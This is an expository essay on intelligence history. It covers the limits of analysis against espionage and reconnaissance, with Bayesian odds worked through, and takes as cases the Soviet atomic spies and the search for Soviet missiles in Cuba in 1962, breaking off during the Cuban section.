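# Decisive secrets obtained by spies, defectors and reconnaissance rather than analysis

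## Secrets, sources and what reasoning can recover

Governments learn about rivals by obtaining new evidence and by reasoning from the evidence they already have. They obtain evidence by recruiting people, flying cameras over territory or intercepting messages. Each kind of work helps the other, but a number of facts that changed wars and crises came mainly from obtaining evidence. Soviet spies carried the design of an atomic bomb out of the American laboratory that built it. A Polish colonel copied the Warsaw Pact's war plans for the CIA. In such cases one can ask whether a clever enough person could have worked the fact out without a spy or a camera.

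On 29 August 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed the area around San Cristóbal in western Cuba, and the pictures showed no construction. On 14 October another U-2 photographed Soviet medium-range ballistic missiles in the same district, and interpreters recognised them the next day. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, holds both sets of pictures. The signs on the ground were slight. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, studied the prints on 16 October and recalled in *Thirteen Days* (1969), his memoir of the crisis, that he saw only ground cleared for a farm or the basement of a house.

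A student of Soviet policy might have guessed that the Soviet Union would send missiles to Cuba, and an engineer could have ruled out most of the island by listing what a launch site needs. But neither could have worked out which field the Soviet planners had chosen, because other fields would have suited them equally well.

### Collection, analysis and estimates

*Collection* means obtaining evidence about a target rather than reasoning about it. A *channel* is any route by which the evidence arrives, such as a person, a document, a photograph, an intercepted signal or a physical sample. *Reconnaissance* is observation by aircraft, satellite or other sensors, and *signals intelligence* is information from intercepted communications, radar or missile telemetry (the measurements a missile radios back during a test flight). Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who ran the CIA's Office of National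 Estimates from 1952 to 1967, reckoned in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that a thousand or more people around the world contributed to any major judgement his office issued, some without knowing it. He listed attachés, eavesdroppers, document procurers, interrogators and photographers among them.

People who secretly pass information to an intelligence service are *human sources*, or *agents*. An *agent in place* stays in an official post while reporting from it, and can keep supplying new documents. A *defector* leaves for the other side, bringing knowledge that starts to go out of date from that day. Two kinds of bad source can look just like good ones. A *controlled source*, or *double agent*, reports what the service being spied on chooses to release, and a *fabricator* invents reports on his or her own initiative. The usual defence against both is *corroboration*, support from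 an independent source.

*Analysis* is drawing conclusions from evidence already held. Kent described it as the method of the natural sciences adapted to politics and strategy, in which analysts search the files thoroughly, form hypotheses about what the material means, and test them against the facts, which rules some out. A CIA profile quotes his remark that no collection technique would ever replace the thoughtful man as "the intelligence device supreme".

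An *estimate* is a formal written judgement by analysts on a question that the evidence does not settle. Kent's office wrote 50 to 80 of them a year for the president and his advisers, and it had trouble with the wording almost from the start. In March 1951 the office called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* that when he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, the lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

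### Four kinds of fact

How far reasoning can go depends a good deal on the sort of fact it is after.

A *fact of nature* is one set by physical law, such as the amount of plutonium that will sustain an explosive chain reaction. Anyone able enough could find it independently with a laboratory, or sometimes with little more than paper, so secrecy protects it only for as long as a rival needs to repeat the work.

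A *hidden fact* is a settled fact about the world that could easily have been otherwise, such as where a missile stands. Kent's example was the Bison, a Soviet heavy jet bomber. Western observers had photographed it parked and flying, recorded its sound and clocked its speed, so nobody doubted that it existed. But no reliable source had touched one, and while some Soviet official knew exactly how many there were, nobody in Washington did. Estimates of this sort generally became more accurate over the years, but they could still be wrong. In 1963 the analysts had to raise their count of another bomber, the Bear, by about fifteen per cent. Kent also noticed that some settled facts, such as the population of Yemen, are not on file anywhere, so a spy cannot obtain them and somebody has to go and count.

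An *intention or belief* is a fact held in someone's mind and perhaps recorded nowhere else, such as a leader's decision to invade or fear of an attack that nobody is planning. Actions are imperfect evidence of intentions and beliefs, and that evidence goes stale faster than evidence of, for example, the position of a concrete launch pad. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who studied the use of probability in intelligence work, observed in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that evidence about Soviet policy on 15 January does not bear in the same way on Soviet policy on 15 February, because governments reconsider.

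An *undecided matter*, or *mystery*, has no answer yet because nobody has decided it. Kent asked what the Soviet stance in Cuba would be in a year, and said the Soviet leaders might have agreed not to make a plan for another six or eighteen months. If so, even a perfect spy in the Kremlin could have reported only their indecision.

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had chaired the National Intelligence Council, the body that manages American national estimates, distinguished secrets from mysteries in his 1996 testimony to a commission on the intelligence services. He defined secrets as things one can steal, such as the size of the warhead on the SS-20, a Soviet missile. Theft does not help with mysteries, such as whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later, because the people one would steal from do not know the answer either. Nye thought that mysteries had become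 a larger share of policymakers' questions since the Cold War, but he did not conclude that theft had become pointless. He suggested, with deliberately rough figures, that clandestine material might supply 90 per cent of an answer about North Korea and 10 per cent of one about AIDS or the environment.

Gregory Treverton, once vice chairman of the same council, made a similar distinction but drew the line in a different place. In *Risks and Riddles* (Smithsonian magazine, June 2007), he contrasted puzzles, which have answers even when nobody can find them, with mysteries, whose answers depend on the future interaction of many factors. An analyst can only "frame" a mystery, by working out which factors matter. He and Nye agree up to this point, but Treverton also counted the September 11 hijackers' plan as a mystery until they boarded, arguing that the clues to it were hidden among too many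 other reports of threats.

By Nye's test, the hijackers' plan was a secret, because they knew it and an informant among them could have revealed it. Treverton classifies questions partly by whether the analyst has too little information or too much, while Nye asks whether anyone has the answer. Nye's distinction is more useful for judging what a spy or a camera can add, but it needs refining. His secrets include both the warhead on a missile and a leader's resolve, and the warhead leaves more to photograph.

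The same question can also change from one kind to another. Early in 1962, Soviet leaders had not decided whether to station missiles in Cuba. By the summer they intended to, and a small circle in Moscow knew of the plan. By October the missiles were at specific, hidden sites on the island. An analyst in Washington faced a different problem at each stage and could not tell which stage had come.

### How evidence limits inference

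Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing one's mind in the light of evidence, has a short form for anyone who thinks in odds:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the revised odds. The mathematician Alan Turing explained this rule to fellow codebreakers during the Second World War in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, published in a typeset edition in 2015. In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure, and two-thirds of those men die in their beds, against a quarter of the men who die of something else. He admitted that these figures were probably hopeless. If a man died in his bed, the prior odds of heart failure are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3,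 so the revised odds are 2 to 3.

If pieces of evidence are independent of one another both when the claim is true and when it is false, their likelihood ratios multiply. Adding their logarithms is easier. Turing used a unit called the deciban, ten of which multiply the odds by ten. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds. Turing's example has two more clues about the dead man. His father died of heart failure (ratio 2.4), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (ratio 10). The three clues together multiply the odds by 64, which is 6 bits. The prior odds of 1 to 4 are minus 2 bits, so the total is 4 bits, or odds of 16 to 1 in favour.

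The date of an attack is the sort of fact that spies steal. Suppose an analyst is certain that an attack will come within 180 days but has no reason to prefer one day to another. Settling the date means removing log₂(180), or about 7.5 bits, of uncertainty. A report that is eight times as probable if the attack will fall on 1 June as if it will fall on any other day supplies log₂(8) = 3 bits. It raises the odds on 1 June from 1 in 179 against all the other days to 8 in 179, a probability of about 4 per cent. Another 4.5 bits or so would bring 1 June only to even odds, and 99 per cent confidence takes around 14 bits in total. Once the analyst has correctly judged the report's ratio, thinking harder about it will not produce the remaining 11.

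A stolen copy of the attack order would be enough to identify the likely day of the attack. Suppose the analyst gives the document a 95 per cent chance of being genuine and assumes that a forger would have picked a date at random. The likelihood ratio is then about 3,400, or nearly 12 bits, and the probability of an attack on the day named rises to 95 per cent. It can't rise further because it is limited by the analyst's trust in the source. Controlled sources and fabricators do damage by winning more trust than they deserve.

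Some secrets can be worked out from available evidence. Turing pointed out that a reasonable amount of enciphered traffic is enough, in theory, to make one key all but certain and the rest virtually impossible. The obstacle is the calculation, which would take too much work for anyone to do directly. A faster or more ingenious reasoner can overcome that obstacle, but somebody must first intercept the traffic.

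People also underuse the evidence they have. In experiments at the University of Michigan, which Zlotnick described in *A Theorem for Prediction*, subjects read an unfolding story of international events and judged how strongly each item pointed to war. When their judgements, multiplied together, implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically gave odds of only 2 to 1 when asked for a conclusion. They lost more than 3 bits of evidence in combining the items, about as much as the report on 1 June was worth. A better reasoner can recover those bits, but not information that is missing from the file.

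A test that the CIA designed in 1967 gives some idea of how much information such reporting provides. Zlotnick recounts that analysts reviewed the 1962 evidence on Cuba, starting from odds of 10 to 1 against Soviet strategic missiles and weighing each item from January onwards. The odds against fell to 3 to 1 by mid-September and were even by the end of the first week of October. Nine months of reporting on a closely watched island had therefore moved the odds by a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits, and the analysts already knew the outcome when they weighed the evidence.

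Individual reports were weak evidence. One informant said that a Cuban, by one account Che Guevara, had boasted that in September his country would be "the buckle" in the belt of bases around the Soviet Union. The analysts combined this with two vaguer hints and judged the three together 1.5 times as likely if missiles were coming as if they were not. They also gave the reports only an even chance of being accurate. Their rule for doubtful reports was to raise the ratio to the power of the reliability, which left 0.3 bits of evidence. A president might well send an aircraft to look if there were an even chance of missiles, but that estimate does not show where they are. Cuba covers about 110,000 square kilometres, and picking out the right square kilometre with no other information takes nearly 17 bits.

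Troop movements can be weak evidence of a government's intentions. An analyst might at first judge troops moving up to a border to be twice as likely if war is coming as if it is not. By the time they move, however, threats and alerts have usually persuaded everyone that the larger country is at least putting pressure on the smaller one, and a government that is bluffing moves troops too. Zlotnick argued that the ratio then falls to about 1 to 1, so the movement barely changes the odds of war. Only evidence that a bluffer would be unlikely to produce could distinguish a bluff from a planned invasion.

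### What makes a secret decisive

A secret is *decisive* if, without it and with everything else unchanged, an important decision, its timing or its outcome would have been different. A secret may have *changed the timing* of something that would have happened anyway, *changed a decision* by leading somebody in authority to choose differently, or *changed the outcome* of the war or crisis itself. The last claim is the strongest and the hardest to support. A stolen document can change a decision in a war that would have ended the same way without it.

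Such tests are uncertain because nobody can rerun the events, and because another source would usually have supplied the missing information. If cloud had hidden San Cristóbal on 14 October, a later flight would probably have photographed the same missiles, in which case the pictures changed only the timing of the discovery. Whether a week or two would have mattered depends on how soon the missiles would have been ready and what President Kennedy would have done once they were. Claims about outcomes are therefore more speculative than claims about timing, because they require a guess at everything that followed, not just at how long another source would have taken to find the same thing.

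The witnesses also have a stake in the answer. Critics asked Kent why his office had not revised its reassuring estimate in early October 1962, when a few suggestive reports had come in. He replied that policymakers had already received the same reports as daily intelligence, and that he very much doubted whether any revision he could honestly have written would have spurred them to urgent action. He may have been right, and few people were better placed to judge, but he was also defending his own office. An officer who has run an agent for ten years is tempted in the opposite direction, to conclude that the agent's reports were decisive.

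### The argument in four premises

The case for the importance of spies and cameras comes down to this:

1. Some decisive facts are hidden facts or intentions.
2. Reasoning can only reweigh possibilities according to the evidence held.
3. In the important cases the available evidence did not single out the fact.
4. The missing evidence came through people or physical access.

Without such channels, therefore, no person, committee or machine would have known the fact, however well they reasoned. They might have guessed a date, and one such guess in 180 would be right, but they would have had no good grounds for confidence in it.

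A handful of good cases would establish the first premise. The second is nearly mathematical, but it is easy to overstate. It does not cover facts of nature, which a reasoner may be able to calculate from known laws. It also assumes that the right possibility is among those being considered. Turing once calculated odds of about 60 to 1 that a cipher followed a certain rule, then warned that he had compared only two theories when the possibilities were endless. Imagination therefore matters, and so does reasoning about where to look. An analyst who cannot work out where a missile is may still be able to tell a pilot which province to photograph first.

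The argument depends mostly on its third premise, a historical claim that has to be checked against what was in the files. The premise fails if the evidence was good enough but the analysts misread it, because then they lacked better analysis. It also fails if the fact never needed singling out because even odds would have been enough to act on.

A more ordinary objection to the fourth premise is that newspapers, scientific journals, refugees and commercial photographs are channels too. If one of them carried the missing evidence, someone could have obtained it without a spy. The argument is weakest for the atomic bomb, because much of what the spies took from Los Alamos consisted of facts about nature, which Soviet physicists might have discovered themselves.

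## Stolen weapon designs: the atomic spies

Soviet physicists knew much of the theory of an atomic bomb before any spy reported on one. In 1939 and 1940 Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zel'dovich calculated the conditions for a chain reaction in uranium. Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, students of the Leningrad physicist Igor Kurchatov, discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped this work, and Kurchatov spent that autumn on the Black Sea coast protecting warships against magnetic mines, as Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025) recount in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*. Because of their earlier work, the physicists who received stolen papers in Moscow over the next few years could understand and check them, and already knew some of what they contained.

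### Fissile material and fast assembly

Anyone building a first atomic bomb has to make enough material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, then assemble it fast enough for it to explode.

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. But uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically and is only slightly heavier, so engineers have to use that small difference in weight to separate the two. They can pump a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers (*gaseous diffusion*) or spin it in centrifuges. Alternatively, they can build a reactor, which physicists of the 1940s called a pile. Inside it, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, a different element, which chemists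 can extract. This avoids separating isotopes, but it takes tens of tons of very pure uranium and a plant that can process intensely radioactive fuel.

The pieces of a bomb's core must come together quickly. The material must stay in an arrangement that cannot sustain a chain reaction until the moment of firing. If the reaction starts while the pieces are still moving into place, its heat pushes them apart and it dies out. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, considered a related case in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. They calculated that a reaction carried by slow neutrons would burst its container and end within about a ten-thousandth of a second, releasing little more energy than ordinary explosives.

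A uranium-235 bomb can work by firing one piece of uranium into another down a gun barrel. Plutonium from a reactor contains an isotope, plutonium-240, that splits spontaneously so often that a gun would bring the pieces together too slowly. In 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory of the American bomb programme (the Manhattan Project), turned to *implosion*, in which explosives squeeze a piece of plutonium from all sides at once until it is dense enough to explode. The idea was simple, but making the squeeze even was one of the laboratory's hardest problems, and the known Los Alamos spies all worked on or near it.

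### What each spy could reach

Among the atomic spies, Klaus Fuchs had the widest view of the bomb project. A German communist who had fled to England, he joined Peierls's group in 1941 and was passing information to Soviet intelligence by 1942. In late 1943 the British sent him to New York, where he worked on gaseous diffusion, and in 1944 he moved to Los Alamos. *Oscar Seborer* (2020), by the laboratory's historian Alan Carr, explains that Los Alamos limited most employees to the information their own jobs required, but Fuchs belonged to the scientific staff and could attend technical meetings across its divisions. He understood the physics of implosion thoroughly and had developed the theory of the control system for the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Carr calls this combined knowledge of weapon design and material production nearly unique among senior researchers.

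On 10 April 1945 Moscow cabled its New York station that Fuchs's latest information on the bomb was of great value. The information covered the explosive method of setting off the weapon and, for the first time from that station, the electromagnetic method of separating isotopes. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Fuchs reported in September 1945 on American production rates and on ideas for improved bombs. The following month Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb.

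Theodore Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at eighteen, was a junior physicist on the plutonium bomb. On leave in New York in the autumn of 1944, he went looking for Soviet intelligence on his own initiative and had some trouble finding it. He passed on a description of the implosion bomb and of ways to purify plutonium. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Why spy?* (2015) that by the 1950s the FBI had a good idea of what Hall had done but lacked the evidence to charge him.

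David Greenglass was an army machinist who worked on models of the shaped explosive charges for implosion. He knew their shapes and how the laboratory cast them, but little of the theory behind them. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran a large network of engineers spying for Moscow, arranged his recruitment.

Oscar Seborer was unknown to the public until the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified him in 2019. The evidence that he spied is strong. The FBI secretly recorded an associate talking about Seborer's time in New Mexico, notes taken from Soviet intelligence files mention a Los Alamos source code-named GODSEND, and Seborer moved to the Soviet Union, where he received a decoration in 1964. No evidence shows what he passed on. In January 2020 the *New York Times* suggested that he probably knew more than the other three and played a crucial part in the Soviet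 bomb. Carr rejected this after tracing Seborer's rank and postings. As an army technician, Seborer worked on the circuit that fired the detonators and would have known next to nothing about producing uranium or plutonium. Carr judged his access roughly equal in value to Greenglass's. He based this on what the rules allowed Seborer to see, and admits that a spy would have tried to see more.

### How Kurchatov used the reports

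The earliest important reports came from London. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister who supervised the atomic work, passed on papers he handled in 1940 and 1941. Beria distrusted such reports and, according to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, suspected a ploy to draw the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. But they contradicted the common assumption in Moscow that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future, and *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, credits them with the Kremlin's new interest in its own nuclear physicists. Flerov had meanwhile pressed for a programme after noticing that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission. In September 1942, with the German army at Stalingrad, the Soviet government ordered physicists to resume uranium research, and within months Kurchatov was leading it.

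In November 1942 Kurchatov sent Vyacheslav Molotov, who oversaw the atomic work for the government, a report that analysed the intelligence and called for a much larger Soviet effort. In March 1943 he compared new material with the results of Soviet physicists in two handwritten letters to Mikhail Pervukhin, a deputy premier. Khariton, who later became chief designer of the first Soviet bomb, and his colleague Yuri Smirnov quoted from these letters in an account reprinted by the online library Libmonster. Much of the material told Kurchatov nothing new. The British had confirmed that uranium splits spontaneously, which Flerov and Petrzhak had discovered. They had also concluded that the charge must stay in two parts until they come together at high speed, but Flerov had already calculated that speed. The number of neutrons released per fission agreed with values that French, American and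 Soviet physicists had obtained by 1940.

Kurchatov was surprised to read that the British regarded diffusion as the only sensible method of separating uranium isotopes. Soviet physicists had thought centrifuges much superior and considered diffusion practically useless for heavy elements. A pre-war proposal, translated by the Wilson Center, relied on a centrifuge designed by Friedrich Lange, and early Soviet research had followed only that method. Kurchatov called the material on isotope separation the most valuable part of the intelligence in a fourteen-page memorandum that Russia's foreign intelligence service released in October 2025. TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025) reports the release, but judging by its length and contents, the memorandum seems to be the letter of 7 March 1943 that Khariton and Smirnov had quoted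 decades earlier.

Kurchatov added diffusion to the programme at once, but he did not simply drop centrifuges. His deputy Isaak Kikoin worked on both methods during 1943, according to *Employees of the Institute of Metal Physics of the Ural Branch*, though the plan for the new Moscow laboratory named only diffusion and electromagnetic separation. The earlier Soviet preference for centrifuges was sound in the long run, because they proved far more economical, and Soviet plants switched to them from the 1960s. Kurchatov could learn from the stolen papers which method the Allies thought they could build in wartime, but not which would be best for Soviet industry twenty years later.

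His second letter to Pervukhin, of 22 March, concerns plutonium. In the intelligence he noticed "fragmentary remarks" that products of the uranium pile might replace uranium-235 in a bomb. These remarks led him to reread articles on the elements beyond uranium that the American journal *Physical Review* had published in 1940, and the articles gave him most of his evidence. He reasoned that the element now called plutonium should split when a neutron hit it, releasing energy and more neutrons, and that it could be extracted from the pile. A bomb could then be made without separating uranium isotopes.

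He did not fully trust the material, and he thought some conclusions, even on important parts of the work, were dubious or badly supported. Soviet laboratories repeated the measurements and calculations, and Moscow sent questions back to its agents. In the April 1945 cable that praised Fuchs, Moscow also asked whether the reaction he described used fast or slow neutrons. Atomic Archive's *Bohr's Opinion and the Technical Council of the Special Committee* describes how Soviet officials sent a physicist, Yakov Terletskii, to ask Niels Bohr whether the Americans were building a superbomb, which Bohr doubted.

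Experiments in Moscow could not easily show whether a source was honest. Corroboration was a better test, and in *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017), Haynes thought a senior physicist, a junior one and a machinist in the same laboratory were an ideal set of sources. Suppose Beria had thought there was one chance in ten that Fuchs was under American control and one in ten that Hall was. If the two risks were independent, the chance that both men were under American control was one in a hundred. Hall had approached the Soviets by himself and used a different courier, which supports treating the risks as independent. Greenglass provided less independent confirmation, since he and Fuchs shared the courier Harry Gold, which later allowed the FBI to trace one from the other. Agreement between Fuchs and Hall was strong evidence that Los Alamos was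 really building this bomb. It was weaker evidence that the bomb would work, because both men would have passed on any mistake the whole laboratory was making. The Trinity test of July 1945 and the bombing of Nagasaki removed that worry, at least for the plutonium bomb.

### A deliberate copy

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, RDS-1, on a tower in the steppe of Kazakhstan, and American aircraft soon detected the fallout. The bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Jewish Currents' *Soviet Oppenheimer* recounts that Khariton acknowledged in 1993 that it was based on material from Fuchs and resembled the American bomb. In 1992 the Russian intelligence service had released documents that included a detailed description of the American design. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998), Khariton objected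 to the publication of two of the documents because he thought they were still too detailed, and officials then ordered the recall of the journal that had printed them.

The Soviet designers copied the American bomb because a failed first test would have been too damaging. Their country had very little plutonium, and the test mattered politically. The American design had already worked twice, in New Mexico and over Nagasaki. Khariton later wrote that intelligence had saved time and helped the project avoid a failure at its first test. The designers were also developing their own lighter, more powerful bomb, which they tested successfully in 1951. They evidently could have designed an atomic bomb without the theft, but a tested design let them use their first plutonium with much more confidence.

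Copying the bomb still required a great deal of physics. Engineers working from stolen drawings had to make every part to specifications that Soviet factories had never met, and to measure the properties of plutonium, which no Soviet chemist had yet held in quantity. *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993) summarises a lecture in which Khariton and Smirnov rejected the idea that Soviet scientists deserved little credit for the first bomb. They also warned, in *The Khariton version*, that some members of the secret service may have exaggerated their own role. Both groups had a reputation to protect. Intelligence officers wanted credit for the bomb, particularly in 1992, when their service was trying to recover its standing after the failed Moscow coup of August 1991, and the physicists had their own reasons for not wanting it seen as an intelligence achievement.

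### How much time the theft saved

Most published estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet bomb project fall between one and two years. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at Kurchatov's institute and have reason to stress its science, accept that the intelligence saved about a year. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews gave one or perhaps two years in *The H-Bomb* (1990), an article mostly about the hydrogen bomb. Haynes gives no number but thinks the saving was large. In his account, the Soviets already had the theory, and espionage showed them how to put it into practice. The Americans had tried several ways of separating uranium and producing plutonium, some of which failed or were very expensive, and Soviet engineers could skip the failures and build a bomb for a fraction of the price. The war had devastated the Soviet Union, so the saving in money and skilled labour may have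 mattered as much as the saving in time.

Wellerstein doubts that anyone can reliably estimate how much time espionage saved, because Soviet scientists redid the work independently. He also points out that making fissile material is most of the work of building a bomb, and that the spies' help with it was limited. The Soviet project's history supports him. Kurchatov's laboratory had 20 kilograms of uranium when it started in 1943, and that July he told the government that the country would need to accumulate 100 tons. In September 1944, after a month studying some 3,000 new pages of secret material from abroad, he complained to Beria that the Soviet position remained completely unsatisfactory, especially in raw materials and separation. Soviet teams later found a large stock of uranium in defeated Germany, which by Soviet accounts saved at least a year, about as much as the conservative estimate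 for all the spying.

The dates after the war suggest that plutonium set the pace:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1945 | Beria receives the detailed plan of the plutonium bomb |
| December 1946 | Kurchatov starts an experimental reactor, with nearly 50 tons of uranium |
| June 1948 | The first production reactor reaches its design capacity |
| December 1948 | The plant that extracts plutonium opens |
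| Mid-1949 | There is enough plutonium for one bomb |
| 29 August 1949 | The bomb explodes |

The Soviet bomb was ready within weeks of its plutonium, almost four years after the stolen design reached Moscow. The stolen design brought the first test forward only if the Soviet designers would otherwise have finished their own after the plutonium was ready, and perhaps they would have. If they had tested only their own version, in 1951, the first explosion would have come about two years later. But they spent effort on the copy that they could have put into their own design, so the stolen one probably saved less than two years.

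A low estimate of the theft's effect seems too simple, because the hints that sent Kurchatov back to the *Physical Review* concerned plutonium, the part of the project that set its pace. The reports of 1941 and 1942 also helped persuade a government fighting for survival to start the project. On the other hand, the programme stayed small until August 1945. Stalin put Beria's committee in charge of an all-out effort two weeks after Hiroshima, when it was public knowledge that an atomic bomb worked. In the late 1940s many American scientists argued that this had been the only real secret. Wellerstein contrasts them with General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, who thought that the know-how of a vast industrial effort would be laborious to reinvent and that written information would speed up a rival. Groves's argument required only that secrecy could delay a rival's bomb, not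 that it could prevent one.

Physicists can work out a workable bomb design without stealing it. In the Nth Country Experiment, American physicists with no weapons experience later designed a workable implosion bomb from open sources. The spies saved the Soviet programme time and money, and gave it confidence that a particular design would work. They also stole some facts that Kurchatov could not have worked out from physics, such as the Allies' choice of diffusion. But a country that wants a bomb doesn't need to know how another country made its own, because there are several methods that work and it needs only one.

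Even a one-year delay in the Soviet bomb could have mattered. When Stalin finally gave North Korea permission to attack the South in 1950, he named three changes that had made it possible, and Haynes reports that the Soviet bomb was one of them. The others were the communist victory in China and an American speech that had left South Korea outside the area under direct American protection. The invasion began in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test, so a year's delay would have put the test after the invasion. It is much harder to say whether Stalin would have waited, since the other two reasons would still have held and he had very few bombs anyway.

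### The hydrogen bomb

Fuchs signed a confession in London in January 1950. Four days later President Truman told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb, and six weeks after that he ordered an all-out programme. Hirsch and Mathews conclude that the Fuchs case definitely influenced the second order. Fuchs had attended a secret conference on the weapon at Los Alamos in April 1946, and many people came to assume that he had given Moscow the hydrogen bomb too. Hirsch and Mathews dispute this. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reprinted their article in December 2025, but it dates from 1990, before most of the Soviet evidence came out.

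They relied mainly on Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and wrote a secret history of the programme in 1952. The design that Fuchs knew, the "Super", was a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An atomic bomb at one end was supposed to start a fusion reaction that would spread along the cylinder. In 1950 calculations at Los Alamos showed that ignition would need enormous amounts of tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that only reactors could produce in quantity, and that the reaction would probably lose heat too fast to spread. Bethe concluded that every important point of the 1946 programme had been wrong, and that a Soviet project based on it must have failed in the same way. In 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller proposed the design that worked, which used the energy of a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel before it burned. Bethe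 thought a series of accidents had led to it, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if Soviet scientists had followed the same course.

Hirsch and Mathews suggested that the Soviet Union, which tested a similar weapon in 1955, got the idea from fallout. Debris from the first American test of the new design, in November 1952, contained heavy elements that could have formed only where neutrons were extraordinarily dense, which a good analyst would take as a sign that something had compressed the fuel. Bethe agreed that the three-year gap was about right. He also said that British scientists had told him in 1960 that they got the idea from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had shared with them. He had no proof that the Soviets had learned it from debris too, but he thought they probably had.

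Later work on the Soviet programme weakens the argument in two ways. In 1948 Andrei Sakharov had proposed a bomb made of alternating layers of light fuel and uranium, in which the heated uranium squeezes the fuel, and the Soviets tested one in August 1953. Soviet physicists therefore understood the value of compression well before the American test. Wellerstein and Edward Geist also argue in Physics Today's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2017) that this layered design, which American experts had dismissed as a dead end, probably helped the Soviets reach the two-stage weapon of 1955. Khariton and Adamskii, two veterans of the Soviet weapons programme, answered the fallout theory with Smirnov in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996).

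Bethe's claim about Fuchs is also incomplete. In the spring of 1946 Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann proposed igniting fusion fuel by compressing it with radiation from a fission bomb. That resembles part of the successful American design, although they meant to use it inside the Super, which would not have worked. Fuchs passed a description to Soviet intelligence in 1948. Soviet physicists made no evident use of the idea for about six years, and historians have not settled whether anyone remembered it when Soviet work on a two-stage bomb began in 1954. *The extraordinarily beautiful physical principle of thermonuclear charge design* (2005), by German Goncharov, one of the designers of the Soviet weapon of 1955, covers both Fuchs's role and the weapon's origins.

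## Finding and identifying the missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 American analysts needed to learn what Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, intended to put in Cuba and where he was putting it. They could not calculate this, whereas Soviet physicists could eventually have worked out most of what the atomic spies told them. Large shipments of Soviet arms began reaching Cuban ports in the last week of July. Guards kept Cubans away from the docks, and crews sometimes lowered trucks into the ships' holds, loaded them there and lifted them out under tarpaulins. By 20 August the CIA had about sixty reports of the traffic and estimated that 4,000 to 6,000 people from the Soviet bloc had arrived since the start of July.

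### The September estimate

Sherman Kent's office issued a special estimate of the buildup on 19 September, ten days after the first missiles had landed in Cuba. *CIA Documents on the Cuban Missile Crisis 1962* (McAuliffe, 1992) reprinted its conclusions. The analysts accepted that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but they thought stationing them there would be incompatible with Soviet practice and far riskier than anything Khrushchev had done before. They believed he mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government and knew that an offensive base might provoke the invasion he was trying to deter. If he did want such a base, they thought one for submarines more likely than one for missiles.

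The argument from past practice was reasonable but weaker than it seemed. Absher, who helped draft the estimate as a junior analyst, recalls in *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (2009) that the argument assumed the Soviets had never placed such missiles outside their own territory and that of their Warsaw Pact allies. According to O'Daly's *Living in the Shadow* (2016), a study of what Britain knew about Soviet bombers and missiles, British intelligence had material suggesting that the Soviets had sent nuclear missiles to East Germany in 1959. So Khrushchev may already have taken a step in that direction, though a much safer one.

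Kent defended the estimate in his 1964 article on how his office worked. He admitted that it was wrong but thought the reasoning was sound, because his analysts had judged correctly how dangerous the move would be and Khrushchev had not. He argued that no method of estimating could tell analysts when an opponent was about to make a dramatic mistake. Khrushchev did have to remove the missiles within weeks, which supports Kent's claim that the move was a mistake. But if analysts cannot foresee an opponent's mistakes, they should give more weight to the chance of one, and Kent's office went on reasoning as before. On 8 October, when the missiles had been on the island for a month, a panel of his board considered how the Soviets would react if Kennedy announced reconnaissance flights over Cuba. The panel thought they would not respond with anything as provocative as medium-range missile bases.

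### McCone's hunch

John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with his own estimators. He first raised the possibility of medium-range missiles on 10 August, at a meeting in the office of Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and repeated the warning to Kennedy on 22 and 23 August. Soviet crews were building sites across Cuba for the SA-2, the type of anti-aircraft missile that had brought down an American U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. The network seemed more elaborate than the defences of most Soviet satellites, and McCone could not see why the Soviets would go to that expense unless they meant to hide something from American aircraft.

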